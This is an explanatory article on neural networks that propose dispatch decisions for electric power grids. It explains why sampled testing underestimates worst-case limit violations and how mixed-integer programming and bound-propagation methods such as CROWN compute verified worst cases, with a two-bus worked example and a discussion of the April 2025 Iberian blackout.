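# Neural network controllers in power grids: protecting against worst cases that testing misses

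## What does a neural network decide in a power grid, and what is a violation?

A neural controller is a trained neural network whose output sets, or directly proposes, an action on an electric power grid, such as how much power each station generates over the next few minutes, the voltage at a substation, or the opening and closing of a line. Grid operators have long used optimisation programs and fixed control rules for these decisions. Researchers propose using neural networks in their place, or alongside them, because a trained network produces a result in a small fraction of the time. However, the physical limits of a grid apply to every decision, while ordinary training makes a network accurate only on average. Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, called the lack of guarantees on worst-case performance a major barrier to adoption, since the largest error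 over all permitted inputs can far exceed the largest error found in testing.

### Buses, lines and limits

A grid consists of buses, lines and generators. A bus is a node where equipment connects, usually part of a substation, and a line joins two buses. Some buses have a generator, some have a load (a demand for power), and some have both. Supply and demand must match from moment to moment. When generation falls short, the rotating machines slow down and the frequency of the alternating current drops below its nominal value, which is 50 hertz in Europe and 60 in North America. A surplus of generation raises the frequency.

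Three kinds of limit matter most here. Each generator has a minimum and maximum output in megawatts (MW), each line has a maximum flow, and each bus has a permitted voltage range. Engineers usually state voltage per unit (pu), as a multiple of a fixed base value for the grid. On a 400 kV base, 420 kV is 1.05 pu. Operators choose generator outputs, but they cannot directly set the flow on a line, because power spreads over all available paths according to the physics of the network. A wrong setting at one power station can therefore overload a line some distance away.

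Voltage depends largely on reactive power, the part of the power in an alternating-current system that moves back and forth between sources and the electric and magnetic fields of equipment without delivering net energy. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the local voltage, and equipment that injects it raises the voltage. Long lines inject reactive power when they carry little load, so voltages tend to rise at those times.

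### Optimal power flow

Optimal power flow (OPF) is the problem of finding the cheapest generator settings that meet demand within all grid limits. Its linear approximation, DC-OPF, has a compact form. Let pᵢ be the output of the generator at bus i, cᵢ its cost per megawatt-hour, dᵢ the demand at that bus and θᵢ the voltage angle there, meaning how far the alternating voltage runs ahead of or behind that of a reference bus. The constant bᵢⱼ describes the line between buses i and j, and Fᵢⱼ is its flow limit. In the formulation of Venzke and colleagues, written out bus by bus, the task is to choose all pᵢ and θᵢ so as to

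- minimise the total cost, Σ cᵢpᵢ,
- with power in balance at every bus: pᵢ − dᵢ = Σⱼ bᵢⱼ(θᵢ − θⱼ),
- with every line within its limit: −Fᵢⱼ ≤ bᵢⱼ(θᵢ − θⱼ) ≤ Fᵢⱼ,
- and with every generator within its range: pᵢ(min) ≤ pᵢ ≤ pᵢ(max).

Every expression is linear, so standard solvers reliably find the true optimum. The name is slightly misleading, because the equations resemble those of a direct-current circuit but the grid still runs on alternating current.

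AC-OPF is the full nonlinear problem. On a line without losses and with reactance x, the active power flow is VᵢVⱼ·sin(θᵢ − θⱼ)/x, where Vᵢ and Vⱼ are the voltages at the two ends. DC-OPF sets both voltages to 1 pu and replaces the sine with the angle difference, which leaves (θᵢ − θⱼ)/x. AC-OPF keeps the voltage product and the sine, and adds losses, reactive power and voltage limits. This makes the problem non-convex, so a solver may stop at a point that is cheaper than all nearby points but not the cheapest overall. Because DC-OPF treats every voltage magnitude as constant, a proof that a neural network respects all DC-OPF limits cannot show whether it causes overvoltage.

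### From five-minute dispatch to control within seconds

Economic dispatch is a close relative of DC-OPF that also holds generating capacity in reserve. Independent system operators in the United States run it every five minutes, according to Van Hentenryck (2025), in *Optimization Learning*. That makes 288 runs a day. Wind and solar power increase the number because their output changes quickly and operators want to examine many possible futures. *Refining Graphical Neural Network Predictions Using Flow Matching for Optimal Power Flow* (2025) refers to hundreds or thousands of OPF solutions a day, each taking seconds to minutes with conventional methods on large systems. For voltage and frequency control, equipment has to respond within seconds or less, which is too little time to run an optimisation over the whole grid.

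Neural controllers for these two timescales are built differently. An optimization proxy predicts the solution of an optimization problem such as OPF instead of solving it. It takes in the demand at each bus and returns generator settings, and each run starts afresh from new demand figures. Van Hentenryck reserves the term for networks with a repair layer, a final calculation that turns the raw prediction into one that satisfies the constraints. The wider definition given here also covers networks without one.

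A feedback controller repeatedly measures the grid and acts on the result, so each action changes the next measurement. For example, a solar inverter may follow a fixed rule that makes it absorb more reactive power as the voltage at its terminals rises. A neural controller replaces that rule with a learned one. An optimization proxy's error has a definite size in one dispatch, and an engineer can compare it with a limit. A feedback controller, however, can drive the grid into a growing oscillation even when every single action is modest. The relevant standard therefore includes stability limits as well as equipment ratings and voltage bands. NERC's *System Operating Limit Definition and Exceedance Clarification*, a white paper from the body that writes North America's reliability standards, lists stability limits as a separate category.

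Neural networks are attractive in both cases because they are fast. A trained network produces an output with little more than a few matrix multiplications. In *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025), networks that predict voltages ran between 6,780 and 60,397 times faster than the conventional solver. Networks that predict generator power ran only 40 to 140 times faster, because each prediction still needed a power flow calculation, which solves the physical equations for given generator settings without optimising anything. However, this slower method met demand in full, whereas the voltage predictions left small imbalances between generation and load. All the networks reached at least 95.8% cost optimality on 5,000 test samples. Their violations were minor on average, but a small average does not rule out a large individual violation.

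For some decisions, a conventional solver does not finish in the time allowed. *Dispatch-Aware Deep Neural Network for Optimal Transmission Switching* (2025) describes a network that chooses which lines to switch off and how to set the generators. On a 300-bus test grid, commercial solvers for this problem ran out of time. The network, which contains a DC-OPF calculation as a layer, took about as long as one ordinary DC-OPF.

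To train an optimization proxy, engineers usually start by declaring an input domain, the set of demands and grid conditions for which the network is meant to work. They draw many demand patterns from this domain and solve the OPF for each with a conventional solver. An algorithm then adjusts the network's weights until the mean squared difference between the network's predictions and the solver's solutions is small. Any later claim about the trained network applies only to the declared domain. Venzke and colleagues, for instance, fixed the grid's layout and allowed only demand to vary.

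A network trained in this way has no built-in mechanism to keep its outputs within the limits. Van Hentenryck points out that it is a regression, so its predictions are unlikely to satisfy the constraints exactly. OPF makes this worse because the cheapest dispatch often loads some line or generator right up to its limit. Depending on its direction, even a small error then either wastes a little money or breaks the limit.

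### A grid with two buses

In a small example grid, demand d at bus B lies between 60 and 120 MW, and this range is the input domain. A cheap generator at bus A produces up to 100 MW at $20/MWh and feeds B over a line with a limit of 80 MW. An expensive generator at B produces up to 60 MW at $50/MWh. The expensive generator is the slack generator, which makes up any difference between predicted generation and actual demand.

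Write g for the output of the cheap generator and s for that of the slack generator. Bus A has no demand of its own, so the whole of g flows over the line. The DC-OPF reduces to minimising 20g + 50s, subject to g + s = d, g ≤ 80 for the line, 0 ≤ g ≤ 100 and 0 ≤ s ≤ 60. The solution is to use cheap power until the line is full:

g*(d) = min(d, 80)

Suppose that training produces this network instead:

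ĝ(d) = d − 0.8·max(d − 80, 0)

The term max(d − 80, 0) is a ReLU (rectified linear unit), the most common building block of the networks in this field. It outputs zero when its input is negative and otherwise outputs the input unchanged. The network's output bends at 80 MW, as it should, and its only error is a weight of −0.8 that should be −1.

Up to a demand of 80 MW, the ReLU term is zero, so ĝ = d, which is the correct output. Above 80 MW, the formula becomes ĝ = 80 + 0.2(d − 80). The correct output stays at 80 MW, but the network's output rises by 0.2 MW for every additional megawatt of demand, overloading a line that is already at capacity.

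| Demand d (MW) | Correct cheap output (MW) | Network's output (MW) | Slack output with the network (MW) | Line overload (MW) | Correct cost ($/h) | Cost with the network ($/h) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| 80 | 80 | 80 | 0 | 0 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| 100 | 80 | 84 | 16 | 4 | 2,600 | 2,480 |
| 120 | 80 | 88 | 32 | 8 | 3,600 | 3,360 |

Both generators stay within their ranges throughout, so the network violates only the line limit. At the highest demand, its faulty dispatch costs $240 an hour less than the exact solver's because it replaces 8 MW of expensive power with cheap power that pushes the line over its limit. A comparison of costs alone would rank this network above the exact solver.

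### What an overload does to a line

A violation is the amount by which a generator output, line flow or voltage falls outside its limits, in megawatts or per unit. For a generator with predicted output p̂, Venzke and colleagues define it as max(p̂ − p(max), p(min) − p̂, 0). For a line with flow f and limit F, it is max(|f| − F, 0), with the absolute value because power can flow in either direction. They then take the largest violation over all generators or all lines. In the two-bus grid, the line violation is 0.2·max(d − 80, 0).

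A line's limit often depends on temperature. Current heats the conductor, and a thermal rating is the flow that keeps it below its maximum operating temperature under assumed weather. FERC's *Managing Transmission Line Ratings* (2022), a rule of the US energy regulator, explains that most transmission equipment can briefly carry a high current without damage because heating takes time. Operators therefore give a line several ratings. The example line in NERC's white paper can carry 800 MVA (megavolt-amperes, a measure of active and reactive power combined) indefinitely, up to 900 MVA for four hours and up to 950 MVA for 15 minutes, but never more than 950 MVA. A flow that stays too high for too long may damage equipment or make the line sag far enough to endanger people below.

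Other grid operators use similar durations. New York's grid operator, NYISO, also defines a four-hour and a 15-minute emergency rating. *Rating Application Levels*, from the Australian market operator AEMO, gives 15 minutes as the minimum period for a short-time line rating.

On this scale the overload in the two-bus grid looks mild, provided someone corrects it in time. A flow of 88 MW on an 80 MW line is in the same proportion as 880 on 800, which the NERC example line could carry for up to four hours. But if demand stays at 120 MW, the neural network will repeat its error in all 48 five-minute dispatches during those four hours. Each line also has its own ratings, and a different line might have much less margin.

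Operators check more than the present flow on each line. NERC's standards require a real-time assessment at least every 30 minutes, covering both the grid's present state and its state after a possible failure. In one of the white paper's scenarios, the example line carries 500 MVA, well within its rating, but losing another piece of equipment would immediately push it to 975 MVA, so the operator must act before anything fails. An optimization proxy that has not learned the limits for the grid after a failure can therefore propose an unacceptable dispatch even if it keeps every present flow within its rating.

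Some excess flows may not count as violations. Van Hentenryck notes that US operators treat thermal line limits in economic dispatch as soft constraints, which the optimisation may exceed at a high penalty price. A conventional solver may therefore also return an overload when the alternatives cost more than the penalty. The neural network in the two-bus grid makes no such comparison, and the slack generator has spare capacity that would remove the overload.

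### What the slack generator absorbs

In the calculation, the slack generator keeps generation equal to demand whatever the network proposes. In the setup of Venzke and colleagues, the network predicts the output of every other generator, and the slack generator supplies the rest of the demand. It therefore has to make up for the network's combined error, but it has limits of its own. If the network in the two-bus grid proposed only 50 MW at a demand of 120 MW, the slack generator would have to supply 70 MW, 10 MW more than it can. In a large grid, many small errors in the same direction add up to the same effect.

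Real grids usually spread an imbalance over many generators, which respond to the change in frequency. If the imbalance exceeds their spare capacity, the frequency keeps changing until automatic protection disconnects customers or power stations.

### What overvoltage does: the Iberian blackout of April 2025

Excess voltage can damage insulation and electronics, so protective relays disconnect equipment when the voltage passes a set threshold. This saves the equipment but may harm the grid. If a disconnected generator was absorbing reactive power, losing it raises the voltage further and the next relay trips.

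Continental Spain and Portugal lost power in this way at 12:33 on 28 April 2025. It was the most severe blackout in Europe in over 20 years and the first caused by overvoltage, according to *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), the media briefing on the official investigation by ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators. The first of three major trips disconnected 355 MW of generation near Granada at 12:32:57. Another 727 MW tripped in Badajoz at 12:33:16, and 928 MW across several provinces a second later. By 12:33:21 all the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had disconnected. POWER's *Anatomy of a Blackout* puts the total loss of generation at more than 2.5 GW in roughly 78 seconds, including smaller losses before and between the large trips. Automatic load shedding, the standard defence against a shortage of generation, activated but could not stop a collapse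 caused by excess voltage.

In the Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025, the upper limit for normal voltage was close to the level at which generators could disconnect. The limit on the 400 kV network was 420 kV in Portugal and 435 kV in Spain, or about 1.09 pu. Meyer-Tien, in *Entsoe presents final report for Iberia power outage*, reports that generators were allowed to switch off at 435 or 440 kV. A passage of the final report, reproduced in the blog post *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026), states that the voltage in Spain was above 1.1 pu for 16 seconds. Europe's incident classification counts an overvoltage as a violation only after 30 seconds, so this one did not qualify, although the grid collapsed. A line, by contrast, may exceed its limit for minutes or hours before harm is done.

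No neural controller appears among the causes the investigators published. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*, the summary of the final report, attributes the blackout to a combination of factors, including oscillations, gaps in voltage and reactive power control, and the disconnection of generators. The briefing's simplified diagram of causes is more specific and shows only conventional equipment and practices. Operators connected shunt reactors, devices that absorb reactive power, by hand. At 12:32 about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was in use, and manual switching was too slow to bring in the rest.

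Two of the findings still bear on neural controllers. The delay with the reactors supports the case for automatic control that acts within seconds. The other finding concerns renewable plants in Spain that ran at a fixed power factor, so they absorbed reactive power in proportion to their active output, regardless of the voltage. When such a plant cut its output, it also absorbed less reactive power, and the voltage rose. ENTSO-E found that quick changes in these plants' output settings could move the voltage about as fast as switching a piece of equipment. An optimization proxy that sets active power using the DC-OPF model could order such a change without accounting for its effect on voltage, which that model leaves out.

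## Why do test samples miss the worst case?

Engineers usually judge a trained network on a test set, which contains demand patterns that they kept out of training. The sampled worst case is the largest violation among the patterns they try. The true worst case is the largest violation over the whole input domain, including patterns that nobody tried. Every pattern they try lies inside that domain, so the sampled worst case can be smaller than the true one but never larger. Venzke and colleagues say they were the first to calculate exact worst cases for networks that predict DC-OPF solutions, and they measured how large the difference can be.

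### The 2020 comparison

The researchers trained networks for seven test grids with between 9 and 300 buses. Each load varied independently between 60% and 100% of its maximum. They left out higher loads because the DC-OPF often had no solution at those levels unless some customers lost supply. For each grid they drew 100,000 demand patterns and solved a DC-OPF for each, using 80% of the results for training and 20% for testing. The networks had three hidden layers of 50 neurons, and each neuron applied a ReLU to a weighted sum of its inputs. Training does not always produce the same network, so they trained five for each grid and averaged the results.

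These networks performed well by the usual measures. Their mean absolute error on the test set was below 1% of the generators' range on every grid. The largest violation in a test sample averaged less than 0.5% of the grid's maximum total load.

Venzke and colleagues then calculated the true worst case by exact optimisation, which the next section explains, and compared it with the largest violation among all 100,000 patterns. Using all the patterns gave sampling a better chance of finding the worst case, because the test set contains only a fifth of them.

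| Grid | Loads | Generator violation, sampled (MW) | Generator violation, true (MW) | Ratio | Line violation, sampled (MW) | Line violation, true (MW) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9-bus | 3 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 1.1 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| 30-bus | 21 | 1.7 | 3.6 | 2.1 | 0.6 | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| 39-bus | 21 | 51.9 | 270.6 | 5.2 | 37.2 | 120.0 | 3.2 |
| 57-bus | 42 | 4.2 | 23.7 | 5.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | – |
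| 118-bus | 99 | 149.4 | 997.8 | 6.7 | 15.6 | 510.8 | 32.7 |
| 162-bus | 113 | 228.0 | 1,563.3 | 6.9 | 180.0 | 974.1 | 5.4 |
| 300-bus | 199 | 474.5 | 3,658.5 | 7.7 | 692.7 | 3,449.3 | 5.0 |

On the 118-bus grid, generator violations averaged 8.2 MW across the test samples and reached 149.4 MW in the worst of the 100,000 patterns. The true worst case was 997.8 MW, almost a quarter of the grid's maximum load. For lines on the same grid, the true worst violation was 32.7 times the worst one in the samples.

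The 13 ratios average 6.7, or 4.6 without that one extreme, and their median is 5.2. Sampling came close to the true worst case only on the smallest grid, and the generator ratio rises steadily with grid size. *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* later found the gap again for the full nonlinear problem, although its calculated figures are upper bounds that may be far above the true worst case.

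The 57-bus grid is an exception for line overloads. None of its 100,000 sampled patterns overloaded a line, and the calculation proved that no pattern in the domain could. The sample alone could not have proved this. On the same grid, the true worst generator violation was 5.6 times the worst one in the sample.

### Why the worst inputs lie at the edge

To find where the largest errors occur, Venzke and colleagues cut the same amount from both ends of every load's range and repeated the calculation for the same networks on the 39-, 57- and 118-bus grids. When they removed 8 percentage points from each end, so that loads varied between 68% and 92%, every worst-case figure fell below 20% of its original value. The worst inputs therefore lay at the boundary of the domain, which also suggests training on a wider domain than the one in use.

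The structure of a ReLU network helps explain this. The network is made of linear pieces, and within each piece every output changes at a constant rate as demand changes. A violation that grows in some direction therefore keeps growing to the edge of the piece or of the domain. In the two-bus grid from the previous section, the line overload starts at 80 MW, where two pieces meet, and grows until the domain ends at 120 MW.

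Training does little to correct these errors. The mean squared error weights every sample equally, and few samples lie near the corners of the domain, so even a large error there hardly changes the average that training reduces. A point at the edge also has training samples on only one side.

The slack generator adds to the problem because it has to make up for the errors of all the other generators. Venzke and colleagues evaluated 35 networks, five on each of the seven grids. In 18 of them, the largest generator violation was at the slack generator, and in 24, the largest line violation was on a line connected directly to the slack bus.

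The 118-bus grid has 19 generators. The network predicts the outputs of 18, and the slack generator makes up for any errors. Suppose each prediction is wrong by 10 MW. If the errors have random signs, they partly cancel, and the slack generator typically has to correct about 42 MW (10 times the square root of 18). If all 18 predictions are too low, it has to supply an extra 180 MW. Most test samples resemble the random-sign case, whereas a worst-case search looks for the input at which the errors add up.

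### What a clean test proves

Suppose engineers test a network on 5,000 new demand patterns and find no violation. If a random pattern has probability p of causing a violation, the chance of 5,000 clean results in a row is (1 − p)⁵⁰⁰⁰. This chance is 5% when p is about 0.06%, so if violations were more common than that, fewer than one such 5,000-pattern test in 20 would come out clean. Statisticians express this as 95% confidence that p is below 0.06%.

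The general rule, called the rule of three, is that after n tests with no violations, the probability of a violation is below roughly 3/n with 95% confidence. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996.

A network that dispatches a grid every five minutes makes 105,120 decisions a year. With a violation probability of up to 0.06%, the clean test therefore allows up to about 63 violations a year. The actual number may be zero, since the rule gives only an upper limit. Demand changes little in five minutes, so any violations would probably come in runs rather than evenly over the year.

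Testing about 315,000 samples without finding a violation would lower this limit to one violation a year. That many tests are feasible because checking for a violation requires only the network's output and the resulting line flows, not an OPF solution for comparison. However, the rule of three limits only how often violations happen, so those that remain possible could be of any size, no matter how many samples pass.

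The rule also assumes that the test patterns come from the same distribution as those the network will receive in operation. A 2022 article in IEEE Power & Energy Magazine on trustworthy machine learning for power systems raises the question of how an operator can trust 99% accuracy if the test set leaves out critical cases.

Suppose engineers test the neural network in the two-bus grid on a year of records in which demand never rose above 100 MW. The largest overload they can find is 4 MW, but the domain allows demand up to 120 MW, where the overload is 8 MW. Testing on more records from the same year would not reveal this larger overload.

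### Why random samples rarely reach the corners

With a single load, drawing test values from the whole domain solves the problem. The highest of 100 random demands between 60 and 120 MW averages about 119.4 MW, which gives an overload of 7.9 MW, almost the true worst case. Sampling also worked well on the 9-bus grid, which has only three loads, but it becomes much less effective as the number of loads grows.

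The 118-bus grid has 99 loads, so its domain is a box in 99 dimensions. A three-dimensional box has 2³ = 8 corners, and this one has 2⁹⁹, or about 6 × 10²⁹. A random sample comes near the corner where every load is at its maximum only if all 99 loads fall in the top tenth of their ranges, which has a probability of 0.1⁹⁹, or 1 in 10⁹⁹.

In about 86% of random samples, at least one of the 99 loads is within 1% of an end of its range, so most samples are near the boundary in this weaker sense. But random sampling rarely puts many loads near their extremes at once. If a bad violation requires five particular loads to each be in a particular tenth of their ranges, one sample in 100,000 will meet that condition, so a data set as large as that of Venzke and colleagues would contain about one. If it requires ten such loads, only one sample in ten billion will.

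Venzke and colleagues used Latin hypercube sampling, which divides each load's range into equal slices and takes one value from every slice. This covers each load's range evenly but still combines the loads at random, so it does not make loads any more likely to reach extremes together.

Independent sampling also keeps total demand close to its average. Suppose that the 60 to 120 MW at bus B in the two-bus grid comes from 99 equal customers who vary independently, each between 0.61 and 1.21 MW. When some are high, others are low, so the total stays close to 90 MW. Its standard deviation, a measure of the typical distance from the average, is only 1.7 MW, compared with 17.3 MW for a single load with the same range. The highest total among 100,000 samples will be about 98 MW, with an overload of 3.5 MW, while the true worst case is still 8 MW. The engineers find a smaller overload than they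 did with records ending at 100 MW, even though they have now sampled from the entire domain.

Baù, Perbellini and Grillo (2025) explain in *A Principled Framework to Evaluate Quality of AC-OPF Datasets for Machine Learning* that, in general, the relative spread of total demand shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of loads, if the loads vary independently and no single load dominates. They add that sampling evenly from any convex region of demand patterns has a similar effect, because in many dimensions most of the region's volume corresponds to totals near the middle.

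In *PGLearn*, Klamkin, Tanneau and Van Hentenryck (2025) show that independent sampling on a grid with 1,354 buses produced a very narrow range of total demand and little variation in flow on the line they examined. They conclude that a model trained on such data can be expected to perform well only within that range. The network is therefore poorly trained at high and low demand, and a test set sampled the same way doesn't reveal the problem because it contains few such cases.

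Better sampling solves part of the problem by testing a network at both high and low total demand. For each sample in its data sets, *PGLearn* scales all loads by one random factor, drawn from a range 40 percentage points wide, then adjusts each load separately by a random amount of up to 20% in either direction. Baù and colleagues first choose a total demand, with every total equally likely, then draw individual loads that add up to nearly that total.

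Other extremes remain rare. For example, a line may carry the most power when loads are high at one end and low at the other, even though total demand is ordinary. If this requires many loads to be high or low at once, random samples will seldom include it.

### Are the worst inputs realistic?

Real loads are correlated. Cold weather raises heating demand across a whole region, and offices open and close at similar hours. A worst case calculated as if every load could vary independently may therefore occur at a demand pattern that never arises in practice.

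*Spatial Network Decomposition for Fast and Scalable AC-OPF Learning (2021)* argues that varying each load independently would produce "unrealistic load profiles" and make the learning task unnecessarily hard. For parts of the French transmission system, it instead generates demand from a system-wide level, differences between regions, and individual noise of only 0.5% of each load's nominal value. *Learning-Assisted Optimization for Transmission Switching (2023)* repeats its own tests with demand correlations calculated from data for the same reason, and notes that correlated demand is easier to learn.

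Klamkin, Tanneau and Van Hentenryck (2025), in *Self-Certifying Primal-Dual Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Batch Economic Dispatch*, acknowledge that the worst-case performance of optimization proxies is often orders of magnitude worse than their average performance. But they object to using worst-case calculations to decide whether proxies can be used. They call the conclusions "overly pessimistic", since only a small fraction of samples perform poorly in practice, and propose a hybrid solver instead.

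Many corners of the domain are indeed implausible. On the 118-bus grid, Venzke and colleagues' domain includes patterns in which every second load is at 100% and its neighbours are at 60%. They did not estimate how likely their worst inputs were, so the 997.8 MW violation may come from such a pattern. In *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, the training and test loads had a correlation of 0.75, but the worst-case calculation covered the full box, so implausible patterns may also explain part of the gap between test and worst-case results there.

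However, correlation between loads makes other corners more likely. On a very cold evening, almost all loads are high. A demand of 120 MW in the two-bus grid is practically impossible if the 99 customers are independent, but it may be an ordinary winter peak if they respond to the same weather. A test set of independent samples therefore contains implausible mixtures of high and low loads and leaves out one of the most plausible extremes.

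The grid is under the most stress when all loads are high together. Generators and lines are then close to their limits, so the slack generator has little capacity left to correct the neural network's errors. When all loads are low together, the danger is high voltage. Serious failures can also require several conditions at once, as the Iberian blackout did. Rare combinations appear in few hours of past records, so they have little effect on the neural network's average score, even where an error would do the most harm.

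Engineers can keep the worst-case standard but exclude the implausible patterns by narrowing the domain. The method of Venzke and colleagues works with any domain that linear inequalities can describe. For example, the inequalities could require two neighbouring loads to stay within 10 percentage points of each other.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Optimality Verification for Optimization Proxies*, used a domain with this kind of limit. Each load equals its reference value multiplied by the sum of a shared factor and an individual deviation of at most 5 percentage points. The shared factor can range from 80% to 120% in the largest domain they considered, but any two loads, each measured as a percentage of its reference value, can differ by at most 10 points.

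Chen and colleagues calculated how much more a proxy's dispatch could cost than the optimal one, counting penalties for overloaded lines. They did not report violations in megawatts. On the 300-bus grid, the largest excess cost was about $546,000 even when they fixed the shared factor at 100%, so that no load differed from its reference value by more than 5%. Letting the shared factor vary by 5% in either direction raised the figure to about $651,000. Limiting how much loads can vary relative to one another therefore does not guarantee a small worst case. We can't tell how much the limit helped, because they did not compare this domain with one in which the loads varied freely.

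Redrawing the domain also means that the guarantee no longer covers the excluded patterns, so the engineers need either evidence that these patterns will not occur or a check that detects them during operation.

### How likely and how large

The dispute over realistic inputs is mainly about how likely a violation is, whereas the worst-case calculation gives only its size. An unlikely violation can still be large. Suppose the largest line overload in 100,000 new random samples is 15.6 MW, the sampled figure for the 118-bus grid. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, the chance that the next sample exceeds 15.6 MW is below 0.003% with 95% confidence. With a dispatch every five minutes, that allows about three larger overloads a year. Each could be 16 MW or 510.8 MW, and there is no way to tell which from the samples.

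If NERC's example line were already loaded to its continuous rating of 800 MVA, operators would have hours to correct an extra 15.6 MW. An extra 510.8 MW would push the line more than 350 MVA above its absolute maximum, which is unacceptable even once.

Realistic samples are the right tool for estimating how often operators will have to intervene, or what a neural network's errors will cost over a year, but they cannot prove that a line will stay below its limit. A worst-case calculation can prove this for a declared domain, but a result of 510.8 MW doesn't show how often such an overload would happen, if at all.

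## How is the worst case calculated?

Apart from their ReLUs, the neural networks described so far consist of linear equations, as does the DC-OPF model of a grid, so an optimisation solver can work with both at once. Engineers enter the network, the grid and the input domain as constraints and have the solver search for the demand pattern that produces the largest violation. If the solver finishes, the result is the true worst case. For larger networks the solver can take too long, and engineers settle for a verified bound, a number proven to be at least as large as the true worst case, though it may be much larger.

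### Each neuron as an on/off choice

A ReLU with input z and output r = max(z, 0) is either off, with r = 0, or on, with r = z. Venzke and colleagues represent the state with a binary variable b, which is 0 for off and 1 for on. They also need two numbers, l and u, such that z stays between l and u for every input in the domain. Four inequalities then reproduce the ReLU exactly:

- r ≥ 0
- r ≥ z
- r ≤ z − l(1 − b)
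- r ≤ u·b

When b = 0, the last inequality becomes r ≤ 0, so r must be 0, and the second inequality then allows only inputs with z ≤ 0. When b = 1, the third inequality becomes r ≤ z, so r must equal z, and the first inequality then allows only inputs with z ≥ 0.

The network in the two-bus grid has a single ReLU with input z = d − 80. Demand d lies between 60 and 120 MW, so l = −20 and u = 40. The network's output is ĝ = d − 0.8r, all of which flows over the 80 MW line. The solver has to maximise the overload, ĝ − 80, and there are only two cases:

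- With b = 0, demand is at most 80 MW and r = 0. The output equals demand, so the flow never exceeds 80 MW and there is no overload.
- With b = 1, demand is between 80 and 120 MW and r = d − 80. The output is 0.2d + 64, which rises with demand and reaches 88 MW at d = 120.

The worst case is therefore an overload of 8 MW at a demand of 120 MW. The earlier test of a few demand values gave the same figure, but the calculation also proves that no value between them causes a larger overload.

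On a larger grid, every neuron gets its own binary variable and four inequalities, and each layer's outputs become the next layer's inputs. The DC power flow equations then convert the predicted generator outputs into line flows. Together, these form a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), a problem with linear expressions in which some variables must be whole numbers. Venzke and colleagues' networks have 150 hidden neurons, so there are 2¹⁵⁰, or about 10⁴⁵, combinations of on and off.

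A solver uses a method called branch and bound to avoid trying every on/off combination of neurons. It first lets each binary variable take any value between 0 and 1. This relaxed problem is easy to solve, and its maximum can't be lower than the true one because it allows everything the original problem allows. The solver then picks a neuron, fixes it as off in one branch and on in the other, and solves both relaxed problems. If the relaxed maximum in a branch is below a violation the solver has already found, it can discard the whole branch.

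As it runs, the solver tracks the largest violation it has found and an upper bound on any violation in the remaining branches. When the gap between the two reaches zero, the largest violation found is the exact worst case. If the solver stops early, that violation is still real, with an input that causes it, and the upper bound is still verified.

The limits l and u strongly affect the solving speed, because wide limits make the relaxed problems less informative. If the limits are too narrow, however, they cut off real inputs and invalidate the proof. Venzke and colleagues started with rough limits and tightened them by minimising and maximising each neuron's value, first over the relaxed problem and then over the full MILP. To simplify the problem further, they set 80% of the weights to zero during training.

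One shortcut that Venzke and colleagues took weakens the claim that their results are exact. If a neuron was always on or always off in all 100,000 samples, they fixed its binary variable at that value, which removed 56.5% of these variables on average. But samples rarely reach the corners of the domain. If a fixed neuron would switch in some corner, its inequalities exclude that corner from the search, and the result may be lower than the true worst case. They do not describe a check for this. The safe alternative is to fix a neuron only when l and u prove that it cannot switch. The shortcut can only lower the calculated violations, so it did not cause the large difference they found between sampled and calculated figures.

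### How a valid bound can be five times too high

Interval arithmetic is the quickest way to obtain a verified bound. It follows the range of each quantity through the network. In the two-bus grid:

- demand d lies between 60 and 120,
- the neuron's input z = d − 80 lies between −20 and 40,
- its output r lies between 0 and 40,
- and the network's output ĝ = d − 0.8r lies between 60 − 0.8·40 = 28 and 120 − 0.8·0 = 120.

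A flow of 120 MW would overload the line by 40 MW. That overload is a valid verified bound, but the true worst-case overload is 8 MW. The calculation reaches 120 MW by combining a demand of 120 MW with a neuron output of 0, although the neuron's output at that demand is 40. Interval arithmetic tracks the range of each quantity but not how the quantities depend on each other.

The error grows with every further step. The slack generator supplies s = d − ĝ. Subtracting the two ranges gives a maximum output of 92 MW, which exceeds the generator's 60 MW limit, but the true maximum is 32 MW. An engineer who relied on interval arithmetic would therefore reject this network for a limit violation that cannot occur.

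A linear bound keeps the connection. Because r ≥ z always holds, r is at least d − 80. The output contains −0.8r, so a lower bound on r gives an upper bound on the output:

ĝ = d − 0.8r ≤ d − 0.8(d − 80) = 0.2d + 64

At a demand of 120 MW this is 88 MW, which recovers the exact overload of 8 MW without any binary variable.

CROWN, a widely used verification method, applies this idea to networks with many layers. It starts from the output and works backwards, replacing each ReLU with a straight line above or below it, depending on whether the ReLU raises or lowers the output. It then substitutes the previous layer's equations and repeats this layer by layer until only the demands remain in the formula. Setting each demand with a positive coefficient to the top of its range and each one with a negative coefficient to the bottom gives the formula's maximum. This step-by-step substitution is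 called bound propagation.

### Better slopes and smaller pieces

The line below a ReLU can have any slope α between 0 and 1, because r ≥ αz holds for every slope in that range. In the two-bus grid, this gives a bound on the flow of 120 − 32α MW. A slope of 0 gives an overload of 40 MW, the same as the interval result, and a slope of 1 gives 8 MW.

The best slope can lie between 0 and 1. If training had produced a weight of −1.2 instead of −0.8, the network's output would fall once demand passed 80 MW, which wastes money but never overloads the line. A slope of 0 again gives a bound of 40 MW on the overload. A slope of 1 gives ĝ ≤ 96 − 0.2d, which is 84 MW at the lowest demand, so the bound on the overload is 4 MW. With a slope of 5/6, the demand cancels out of the formula and the bound on the output is exactly 80 MW, which proves that there is no overload. An extension called α-CROWN searches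 for good slopes by adjusting them in small steps that tighten the bound.

In a network with many neurons, even the best slopes usually leave some error, because one set of lines has to cover the whole domain. β-CROWN therefore adds branch and bound. In the example with the weight of −1.2, it could split the problem at 80 MW. The neuron is off below that point and on above it, so the formula is exact in both parts, and the false overload of 4 MW disappears even with a slope of 1.

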